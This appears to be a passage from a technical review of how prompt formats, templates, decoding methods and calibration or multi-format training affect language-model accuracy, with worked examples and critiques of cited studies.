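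Masking didn't help when a model had misunderstood the task. When asked to search the web and then send an email, Qwen3-0.6B produced only the search, with or without a mask, because the schema accepted a single action. Llama-3.2-1B produced both actions under one library and received full marks, even though the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, found accuracy losses from masking in models with up to 3 billion parameters. On two-step arithmetic, three models gave the right answer 32.2% of the time when the prompt asked for JSON and 5.3% of the time when a mask enforced it. If only correct answers in valid JSON are counted, the mask did better, with 5.3% against 3.3% for the prompt. SmolLM2-1.7B was more accurate with masking over the whole set of tasks, though its accuracy differed between two programs used to run it.

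Another of Ray's results seems to contradict the proof. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn meeting requests into calendar entries. All its entries were valid with and without masking, but masking lowered accuracy from 91.5% to 48.0%. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

If the mask permitted everything the unmasked model wrote, accuracy should have stayed the same, so something else must have differed between the two runs. The order of the fields may have differed, because a validity check accepts JSON fields in any order while some masking software enforces the order in the schema. The prompt may also have differed. The version printed in the paper doesn't name the required fields, but every unmasked entry contained them, so the model must have received further instructions.

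Recording $Z_t$ while replaying the unmasked entries through the mask would narrow down the cause. A value below 1 would show where the mask rejected a valid entry. If $Z_t$ stayed at 1 throughout, the error would lie in the prompt, the sampling settings or the software that ran the model, not in the mask.

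## Evidence from decoding: where two runs part, token by token and layer by layer

Comparing two finished replies can show that a format changed the answer, but not where the runs diverged. Researchers look for that point in two processes, either of which can be called "decoding dynamics". The first is the generation of the whole reply, as the model adds each new token to its input before predicting the next. Each of those predictions also forms gradually, as successive layers update the hidden state, and this is the second process.

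### One token and everything after it

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is asked who the British head of state is and begins its reasoning with "The current year is". The next token might be 2024 or 2021. The table gives invented probabilities under two prompt formats.

| Event | Format 1 | Format 2 |
|---|---|---|
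| The next token is 2024 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| The next token is 2021 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| The reply names King Charles, if the year is 2024 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| The reply names King Charles, if the year is 2021 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| The reply names King Charles, overall | 0.52 | 0.49 |

Under greedy decoding, format 1 leads to King Charles and format 2 to Queen Elizabeth. The format moved one probability by four points, which was enough to change the year the model chose, and every later token depends on that year. The model is almost certain of the final name in both runs, so checking only that probability would miss the earlier near-tie between the two years.

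### Runs that part with the same prompt

When two tokens are almost equally likely, a small difference in rounding can change which one the model picks, even when the prompt is unchanged. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran six open models with up to 7 billion parameters in two 16-bit number formats, which round slightly differently. With the same prompts and greedy decoding, between 49% and 100% of replies differed, depending on the model and benchmark. For Qwen2.5-3B, switching number formats changed whether the final answer was correct on 19% of grade-school mathematics problems.

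In TinyLlama, 59 of 100 replies to such problems differed. Where they diverged, the median gap between the two highest logits was about 0.00001, compared with 5.9 in replies that stayed the same. Rounding error had built up through the layers in both groups, and its size didn't predict whether a token flipped.

*Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026) found the same with a faster generation method that should leave greedy output unchanged. At the 47 distinct points where the runs diverged, the top two logits were at most 0.023 apart, compared with a median gap of 3.0 across all positions. The median position of the first difference was token 38. About two thirds of the altered replies later matched the original for at least eight consecutive tokens, so runs can converge again after they diverge.

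The first token that differs between two runs shows where the model was nearly undecided, which may not be where the difference originated. A new separator changes the hidden states from the separator onwards, but the text may stay the same for dozens of tokens until two candidate tokens have nearly equal probabilities. Studies that compare formats also need a baseline, such as the share of replies that change when only the numerical rounding changes.

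### Forking tokens

Bigelow and colleagues looked for tokens that decide the outcome of a reply, which they call forking tokens. They generated one reply to each question and went through it position by position. At each position they took up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5%, inserted each in turn, and had the model finish the reply 30 times. A second model then extracted the final answers. If $o_{t,w}$ is the distribution of final answers after inserting token $w$ at position $t$, the distribution at that position is:

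$$o_t = \sum_w P(w \mid x_{<t})\, o_{t,w}$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the prompt and the reply so far. A sudden change in $o_t$ from one position to the next marks a fork. The method took about a million tokens per question, so the researchers used GPT-3.5 and only 30 questions for each of seven tasks. A statistical model found at least one sudden change in 63% of replies on the last-letters task, 43% on MMLU and 27% on grade-school mathematics, but found none on a coin-flip task.

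In one reply about a film actress, the correct name, Robin Tunney, was the most likely answer until token 34, where the model wrote "Mia" instead of "Robin". Nearly all continuations from there ended in the wrong answer. In one arithmetic problem, the likely answer depended on whether the next token was an opening bracket or the word "by", which looks like a purely stylistic choice. Other forks are less informative. In a physics question, the distribution over answers collapsed when the model wrote the 9 of "9.8 m/s²", because the 9 was already the start of its answer.

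Bigelow and colleagues also estimated how often a sampled reply would avoid every token that strongly shifts the outcome, and the task averages ranged from only 13% to 33%. Small risks add up over a long reply. If each of 100 tokens has a 1.5% chance of strongly shifting the outcome, the reply has a 22% chance of avoiding any such shift. The paper's estimates are rough. The printed formula probably contains a mistake, because it would make the chance of having avoided such a shift rise as the reply gets longer instead of fall. The calculation also weights each sampled continuation by its probability, although likely continuations already appear more often in the sample. A few short, likely replies could therefore dominate and make the changes look sharper than they are.

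The experiment kept each prompt fixed, so it shows how much a token can affect the reply but not whether a change of format affects the reply through such tokens. To test that, a researcher could take the first differing token from a run in format B, insert it at the same point in a run in format A, and let the model continue. If the model then reached B's answer, the format would be affecting the answer mainly through the generated text. If it returned to A's answer, the prompt would still be influencing the later tokens directly.

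Later work looked for ways to find forks with less computation, often using the entropy of the next-token distribution. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) notes that entropy is also high when probability is split between interchangeable words, such as "company" and "company's", and recommends sampling continuations instead. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) illustrates the problem with one long reply by OLMo-3.1-32B-Think. Of the ten forks chosen by entropy, six fell in the last part of the reply, where all 16 sampled continuations already reached the right answer. Ten forks chosen by a measure of changes in the model's expected answer all fell in the first 26% of the reply, while the outcome was still undecided.

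According to *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026), 83% of forks on a set of competition mathematics problems fell within or just after a key reasoning step. That figure means little without knowing what share of all tokens fall in such places, since that share could be nearly as high in a mathematical solution. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) connect forks with hidden states, finding that changing a model's activations steered its reply more easily at tokens where the model was more uncertain.

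### Models that don't write from left to right

A diffusion language model starts with a reply made entirely of blanks, called masked positions. This masking is unrelated to the masking of forbidden tokens in constrained decoding. At each step, the model predicts a token for every blank at once, keeps the predictions it is most confident about, and leaves the rest blank. Changing the template can therefore alter which position the model fills first as well as which token it puts there.

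Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evaluation Inconsistency in Diffusion Large Language Models*, traced one pair of runs with nearly identical templates. The runs differed at the first step, when the model filled position 2 under one template and position 1 under the other. Yet the finished replies had their first mismatch at position 20, and mismatches became more frequent after that.

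Comparing tokens by position can exaggerate such disagreement. "The answer is Jupiter" and "So the answer is Jupiter" differ at every position, although one has only gained a word. Zhang and colleagues therefore also used edit similarity:

$$S(r, r') = 1 - \frac{D(r, r')}{\max(|r|, |r'|)}$$

$D$ is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one reply into the other, and $|r|$ is the number of tokens in a reply. If we ignore capitalization, the two sentences about Jupiter have a similarity of 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

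The researchers then tested LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion model, on grade-school mathematics with eight templates that differed only in single words or characters. The table shows results for filling one position per step and for parallel decoding, which fills several. It also includes Qwen3-8B, which generates text from left to right, for reference.

| Model and decoding method | Average accuracy | Best minus worst template |
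|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.7% | 0.9 points |
| LLaDA, one position per step | 77.6% | 1.1 |
| LLaDA, every position above 90% confidence | 77.6% | 1.4 |
| LLaDA, two positions per step | 74.3% | 3.2 |
| LLaDA, four positions per step | 66.0% | 3.8 |

Filling several positions at once can produce mismatched tokens, because the model chooses each one without conditioning on the others. Suppose "New York" has a probability of 0.35, "New Jersey" 0.20 and "Los Angeles" 0.45. The most likely first word is "New", at 0.55, and the most likely second word is "Angeles", at 0.45, so filling both together gives "New Angeles". Filling "New" first would make "York" the most likely next word. When several combinations have similar probabilities, a small change in the prompt can lead to a different mismatch.

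Zhang and colleagues conclude that diffusion models vary much more across templates than Qwen3-8B does, but the difference is only 0.2 points when the diffusion models decode one position per step. LLaDA's accuracy with one of the eight templates ranged from 76.4% to 78.0% across four types of graphics processor, a wider range than the eight templates produced on one processor.

Parallel decoding also didn't always increase sensitivity. Across a second set of templates, which changed the wording more, accuracy varied by 10.3 points when the model filled one position per step. When it filled every position above a confidence threshold, accuracy varied by 9.4 to 11.5 points, depending on the threshold. The clearest increase therefore comes from methods that fill a fixed number of positions even when the model isn't confident about them.

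### Answer formats and unrequested reasoning

A task format can also determine whether the model writes any reasoning before its answer. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) rewrote multiple-choice questions with numerical answers in two ways, as open-ended questions and as checks of a proposed answer. For example, a question asking for the area of a rectangle lost its four options in the open-ended version and became "Proposed answer: 50. Is it correct?" in the other.

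They ran Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode off and an instruction to put the final answer in a box. They used GPT-5.5 to label whether any text before the answer contained a reasoning step. In a separate check, its labels matched human annotators' labels 98.8% of the time.

| Version of the question | Reply contains only the answer | Reply contains explicit reasoning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
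| Checking a proposed answer | 62.5% | 36.9% | 78.9% |
| Multiple choice | 10.5% | 87.0% | 77.8% |
| Open-ended | 0.0% | 90.1% | 52.6% |

The model reasoned less when it only had to check a value. Accuracy was about the same for checking and multiple choice, but guessing would score about 50% on checking, if half of the proposed answers are right, and at most 25% on multiple choice. Open-ended questions produced the most reasoning and the lowest accuracy, so the amount of reasoning can't explain the gap in accuracy. Losing the answer options probably matters more, as it did in the calculations that Ran and colleagues studied.

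In a broader test of six models on separate benchmarks, Lei and colleagues added a written instruction to skip reasoning, which switching off the reasoning mode does not provide: "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning." The share of replies with explicit reasoning fell from 5.2% to 0.1% on yes/no questions and from 45.6% to 5.4% on multiple choice, but only from 99.7% to 62.0% on open-ended mathematics. Accuracy on the open-ended problems fell by about 15 points on average.

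A stronger intervention prefilled the reply with "The answer is" and the start of an answer box. Across four models, mean accuracy fell by 9 points on yes/no questions, 18 on multiple choice and 51 on open-ended mathematics. This suggests that writing out the working helps models reach open-ended answers, and that a format that discourages it can lower accuracy. Some of the loss may come from the awkward opening, because some replies left the box empty or put the working inside it. The study measured only visible text, so a model that writes no reasoning may still do substantial computation in its layers.

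### Reading a prediction between layers

Researchers can follow a prediction through the layers with the logit lens, which reads each hidden state as if it were the last. If $W_U$ is the model's output matrix and $h_\ell$ the hidden state after layer $\ell$, the logits are as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

$$z_\ell = W_U h_\ell$$

If "Jupiter" ranks 900th after layer 10, 12th after layer 20 and first after layer 25, the prediction seems to form between layers 10 and 25. But $W_U$ is trained to decode the final hidden state, and earlier layers may store the same information in another form, so a low rank at layer 10 may mean only that the lens can't decode that layer.

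The tuned lens adds a translation step for each layer:

$$z_\ell = W_U (A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Researchers train the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ to make the lens's distribution match the model's final output. This makes early layers easier to read, but it also lets the lens predict an answer before the model has computed it. If the hidden state at layer 5 contains cues that usually lead to "Jupiter", the lens can learn to predict "Jupiter" there, even though the model computes the answer in a later layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that the tuned lens skips intermediate computation more than the logit lens does.

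A newer method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to an intermediate state would affect the final layer, averaged over many prompts. It is meant to show which words a state tends to promote later in the text, not just as the next token. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers.

Lenses, like probes, show what can be decoded from a hidden state, but not whether the model uses it, as Barez and colleagues stress. The study of lexical task heads therefore also inserted the heads' outputs into other prompts.

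### When a banned word wins

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, combined the logit lens with patching to study instructions such as "Do not use the word 'Paris'". Because the experiment varies an instruction rather than layout, it is evidence about how to locate a divergence but not about the effects of separators or templates. It used 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as "Spill the ___", and ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each prompt both with and without a ban on that word. Under greedy decoding, the model used the banned word on 624 prompts.

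Most failures occurred on prompts where the banned word had a probability of at least 0.8 without the ban. For these prompts, the table gives the average probability of the word's first token after the last layer.

| Outcome with the ban | Probability without the ban | Probability with the ban |
|---|---|---|
| The model avoided the word | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| The model used the word | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The model has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Through layer 21, the logit lens gave the banned word a probability near zero in every group. The successful and failed runs separated only in layers 22 to 27. In the last layer, the MLP raised the word's logit by 12.4 in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention lowered it by 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes.

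The cause could arise earlier than layer 22. Before that layer, the lens couldn't detect the word even without the ban, so it couldn't have detected an earlier difference in how the model processed the ban. Rana also defined failure by the model's output, so the probabilities had to separate by the last layer.

Patching gives better evidence. Rana replaced the hidden state at the last position with the one from the run without the ban, one layer at a time. In successful runs, this raised the banned word's probability by at most 0.07 up to layer 25, by 0.24 at layer 26 and by 0.38 at layer 27. The layer 27 result is inevitable, because the final state determines the output. The small effect at layer 25 is more informative, because it shows that the remaining two layers suppressed most of the word's probability even when the ban had never affected the last-position state they received. That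 suppression must have come through attention to earlier positions, as in Liu and Chu's patching experiment.

In failed runs, patching lowered the word's probability by up to 0.15, and Rana infers that the ban had primed the model to produce the word. But the patching sample was balanced across levels of initial probability, so it underrepresented prompts where that probability was at least 0.8. These made up 20% of failures in the sample, compared with 70% of all failures. On these prompts, the ban usually lowered the word's probability, but not enough to stop the model from producing it. The ban raised the word's probability in 27% of all failures and 13% of successes.

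The banned word received more attention than "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so this pattern does not explain the failures.

### Similar paths to right and wrong answers

Errors may not show up as an unusual path through the layers. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, applied the tuned lens to five open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from 11 datasets. For each question, they tracked, layer by layer, the probability of the option letter the model finally chose. On average, this probability rose abruptly at about the same layers whether the choice was right or wrong, though it ended lower for wrong answers.

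They also recorded the prediction depth, the layer after which the leading letter no longer changes. In the paper's full results, wrong answers tended to settle later in 81 of 85 combinations of model and dataset. But the correlation exceeded 0.3 in only 27 of the 85, so prediction depth is a poor way to tell whether an individual answer is wrong.

These results are compatible with Rana's because the two studies tracked different things. Kim and colleagues tracked whichever letter the model chose, so the curve had to rise whether the answer was right or wrong. Rana tracked one fixed word, which the model chose in failures but usually not in successes, so the curves had to diverge. A researcher comparing two formats of the same question should therefore track the same answer in both, since tracking only the chosen answer could produce almost identical curves for opposite answers. With multiple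 choice, this means tracking the correct option even if its letter changes.

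## Remedies as tests of the explanations

If an explanation is correct, removing the cause it proposes should reduce format sensitivity. If a format fails because it biases the model towards one label, subtracting that bias, which researchers call calibration, should restore accuracy. If a format fails because it was rare in the training data, training on several formats should help, and the benefit should extend to formats left out of that training. If it doesn't, the model may have learned only the formats it was trained on.

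### Contextual calibration

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found in *Calibrate Before Use* that GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent among the worked examples, appeared near the end of the prompt, or were common words in its training text. When three of four example film reviews were positive but the last was negative, a version with 2.7 billion parameters answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time.

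Contextual calibration measures this bias by putting a placeholder such as "N/A" where the question would go. The placeholder gives no reason to prefer either label, so any preference counts as bias. Let $\hat{p}$ be the label probabilities for a real question and $\hat{p}_{\text{cf}}$ those for the placeholder. The corrected scores are:

$$\hat{q} = \text{softmax}(W\hat{p} + b), \qquad W = \text{diag}(\hat{p}_{\text{cf}})^{-1}, \quad b = 0$$

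Multiplying by $W$ divides each label's probability by the probability that label got after the placeholder, and the softmax doesn't change the order of the labels. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being Positive and 38.2% of being Negative. If a real review gets 55% for Positive and 45% for Negative, the scores become 0.55/0.618 = 0.89 and 0.45/0.382 = 1.18, so the answer changes from Positive to Negative. With two labels, the method only moves the threshold for answering Positive, here from 50% to 61.8%.

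Across 15 formats for classifying film reviews, calibration raised GPT-3's average and worst accuracy and made accuracy less variable. With one prompt that produced too many Positive answers, a 68% threshold for answering Positive would have given 94% accuracy. The model had ranked the reviews almost correctly but used the wrong threshold, as the label-bias explanation predicts.

However, the choice of placeholder mattered. With one worked example, accuracy on film reviews was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% with "the" as the placeholder and 79.3% with a string of random letters. A placeholder can also carry meaning. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of a task that asks whether a sentence answers a question. If "N/A" replaces both the sentence and the question, they match, which pushes the model towards answering yes.

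### Balance and accuracy

Batch calibration uses no placeholder. It takes a batch of $B$ real questions and subtracts each label's average log-likelihood over the batch:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \left[\log P(y \mid x) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \log P(y \mid x_i)\right]$$

The correction is the same for every question, so it can remove a constant bias towards one label but can't supply missing information about a question. The table gives invented log-odds of Positive against Negative for two models that answer Positive every time.

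| Correct label | Model 1, before | Model 1, after | Model 2, before | Model 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Positive | 4 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Negative | 2 | −1 | 4 | 1 |
| Negative | 1 | −2 | 1 | −2 |

Both models start at 50% accuracy, and calibration makes both give two answers of each kind. This raises model 1's accuracy to 100% but leaves model 2's at 50%.

Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, ran this test on five models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, three of them diffusion models. They used 20 pairs of label words, such as "positive" and "negative" or "circle" and "square". In 45 of 86 conditions, the model gave mostly the same label whatever the question was. Contextual calibration repaired 16 of the 45. Batch calibration restored balance between the labels in all 45 and accuracy in 36.

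Subtracting the average score restored balance in all 45 conditions. Guo and Yuan treat this as a distinctive sign of a constant bias, but the result is close to automatic, because subtracting the average leaves roughly half of almost any set of scores above zero. The recovery of accuracy in 36 conditions is better evidence, because it could happen only if the model's scores still distinguished the questions. In the other nine conditions, they did not. The experiment varied label words and the order of examples, so it doesn't show that a separator or a line break affects the model through the same bias.

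### Five methods compared

Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, tested remedies for sensitivity to layout. They used eight open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The formats differed in components of Sclar and colleagues' grammar, such as separators and casing. For each model, the researchers compared the spread over ten formats under each remedy with the spread under an ordinary prompt containing two worked examples.

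| Method | Models with a significantly smaller spread | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | 6 of 8 | Higher |
| Averaging label probabilities over five formats | 4 of 8 | Lower |
| Fine-tuning on varied formats | 1 of 8 | Much higher |

A fourth method penalised answers that changed when random tokens replaced part of the prompt, and it ranked last in prediction quality. Adding a penalty for inconsistent answers gave lower accuracy and a larger spread than fine-tuning on varied formats alone.

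The success of batch calibration suggests that part of the difference between formats is a constant bias towards some labels. But the method works best when the labels are about equally common. If 90 of 100 correct answers are "yes" and calibration splits the answers evenly, at least 40 must be wrong. When Seleznyov and colleagues made one label correct in 90% of cases, batch calibration's average rank among the five approaches, including the ordinary prompt, worsened from 2.6 to 3.2, the largest drop of any.

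The fine-tuning result counts against the idea that unfamiliar formats cause the problem. Training on the same tasks in many formats made the models more accurate, but the spread shrank significantly in only one model and grew in another. However, this fine-tuning trained only a small set of added weights for a single pass through the data, so more extensive training might work better.

Changing the scoring rule also had a large effect on how much accuracy varied across formats. For Gemma 2 9B, two standard deviations of accuracy across formats was 32 points when the written reply had to match the answer exactly, and 3 points when the researchers ranked the possible answers by probability. Hua and colleagues found more variation with probability ranking than with written replies, but they used a lenient judge to score the replies.

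The researchers also tested two larger models on ten of the tasks, with these results in percentage points.

| Model | Spread | Spread with majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.0 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.1 | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2 | 1.8 |

Majority voting takes the model's most common answer across several formats. It needs no access to probabilities, and it reduced the spread in 19 of 20 combinations of model and task. Before voting, the spread was still 8 to 10 points on some tasks, even in these models.

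### Consistent answers can be wrong

Majority voting would reduce the spread whatever the cause of the variation, so its success doesn't favour any explanation. It can also make wrong answers more consistent. Suppose a model answers a yes/no question correctly in 80% of formats, and its errors in different formats are independent. A majority vote over five formats is then right 94% of the time. If the model is right in only 30% of formats, the vote is wrong 84% of the time, compared with 70% for a single format.

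Label bias can also make answers look consistent. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *On the Relation between Sensitivity and Accuracy in In-Context Learning*, measured how often GPT-J-6B and GPT-Neo-2.7B changed their predicted label when the instruction or the order of the examples changed. This rate was 99% higher after calibration, which suggests that the models had seemed consistent partly because they kept giving the same label.

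This is consistent with the smaller spreads that Seleznyov and colleagues found with calibration. A model that always answers "Positive" in one format and "Negative" in another changes every answer, but scores 50% both times on a balanced test, so its spread is zero.

### Training on four versions of each question

A measure that counts only correct answers avoids this problem. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* reports the share of questions that a model solves in all four formats: multiple choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended. Other language models rewrote 11,842 benchmark questions into these formats, with three wordings for each format. A format counted as solved if the tested model answered at least two of the three wordings correctly. People checked a sample and found that 91.7% of the rewrites kept the intended answer,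 so some failures may come from the rewriting.

The table gives results for GLM4-9B, an open model, on questions kept out of training. The two middle rows used the same number of training items, and the last row about twice as many.

| Training | Solved in all four | Multiple choice | True/false | Fill-in | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.1% | 47.7% | 62.6% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Multiple choice only | 12.1% | 53.2% | 63.5% | 22.6% | 26.6% |
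| 30% of questions in all formats, the rest in multiple choice | 17.0% | 51.6% | 73.9% | 28.0% | 30.7% |
| All questions in all formats | 19.6% | 52.7% | 77.5% | 32.5% | 34.2% |

Training on every format raised accuracy in every format and also improved consistency. Of the questions the model solved in at least one format, it solved 15.8% in all four before training and 21.3% after. For Llama-3.1-8B, this share doubled from 6.7% to 13.4%. For GLM4-32B, it rose from 26.0% to 31.1%. Even before training, this larger model did better than the trained 9-billion-parameter one.

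The amount of training can't explain the gains, because the same amount of multiple-choice practice didn't change the share of questions solved in all four formats. The study attributes the gains to the variety of formats. But the open-ended and fill-in versions also gave the model practice in writing out answers, which multiple choice doesn't provide. Training a model only on open-ended questions would show whether variety matters beyond that practice.

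### Formats left out of training

The mixed training included every format in the four-format tests, so the gains there don't show transfer to new formats. The closest evidence comes from the model trained only on multiple-choice questions, which showed almost no transfer. Its multiple-choice accuracy rose by 5.5 points, while its fill-in accuracy fell by 2.2 points and its open-ended accuracy stayed the same. BIG-Bench Hard, a separate set of difficult reasoning tasks, tested the model trained on all four formats on new questions in familiar formats. The training raised accuracy by 1.2 points or less in each of three formats.

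*Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) trained on some prompt formats for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and tested on five held-out formats. More training formats generally raised both accuracy and agreement on the held-out formats, although on one of the four datasets, going from five to ten training formats slightly lowered the results. Training on varied formats can therefore improve results on new formats when the task stays the same.

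Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, ran a harder test that used new tasks as well as new templates. They trained four base models on 48 datasets, using either one template per dataset or several, and tested them on 11 datasets from other kinds of task. Their main score was Rouge-L, which measures how much the written answer overlaps with the reference answer. They also ranked the possible answers by probability. Each cell of the table gives two scores, the first after training on one template per dataset and the second after training on several with a single template per batch.

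| Model | Best template, written answer | Worst template, written answer | Worst template, ranked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 61.8, 64.8 | 30.8, 44.9 | 42.9, 42.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 62.9, 63.4 | 21.0, 36.3 | 40.3, 41.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.3, 76.0 | 41.6, 46.2 | 45.7, 46.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.0, 72.3 | 51.9, 49.3 | 45.8, 44.9 |

For written answers, training on several templates greatly improved the two small models' worst scores without lowering their best. Longer training on a single template raised Llama 3.2 1B's worst score only to 24.2, so extra training steps don't explain the gain. However, Llama 3.1 8B's worst score fell. Across all methods tested, the gap between the best and worst template was still 40–57% of performance.

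Putting all the templates for a question in the same batch narrowed the gap further, but mainly by lowering the best score. Sadrieh and Štefánik attribute this to conflicting updates, since at least two templates pushed in opposite directions on 57–64% of the model's weights. That share is not especially high, because five unrelated updates would conflict on about 94%.

They also tested two remedies aimed at specific causes. One added a penalty when a model's output probabilities differed between templates. For Llama 3.2 1B, this reduced the differences on familiar tasks but not on new ones. On the new tasks, single-template training gave the most similar output probabilities but also the lowest worst-case score. Similar output probabilities are therefore not a reliable sign that a model performs well across templates.

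The other remedy trained models to give versions of the same question similar hidden states, which Liu and Chu's explanation suggests should help. It usually did no better than mixing templates. The training grouped the versions strongly only at the end of the answer, where it was applied. At the end of the prompt, where the model begins to write, it grouped them hardly more than other methods did. Because the remedy didn't produce the change the explanation calls for, its failure is weak evidence against the explanation.

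As the table shows, after training on several templates, Llama 3.2 1B's worst score rose by 15.3 points for written answers but only 1.5 for ranked answers. Qwen3-0.6B's worst score rose by 14.1 points for written answers and fell by 0.1 for ranked answers. Most of the improvement in the small models may therefore have come from learning to write an answer in the expected form, not from getting better at choosing the right one. However, the ranked scores were not far above the roughly 42% expected from guessing, so they could have missed some real improvement.

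A stronger test of the training explanation would use a task format left out of training, such as open-ended questions after training on multiple-choice, true/false and fill-in ones. Scoring both the model's written replies and its ranking of possible answers would show whether any gain came from choosing better answers or from writing them in a form the scorer accepts.
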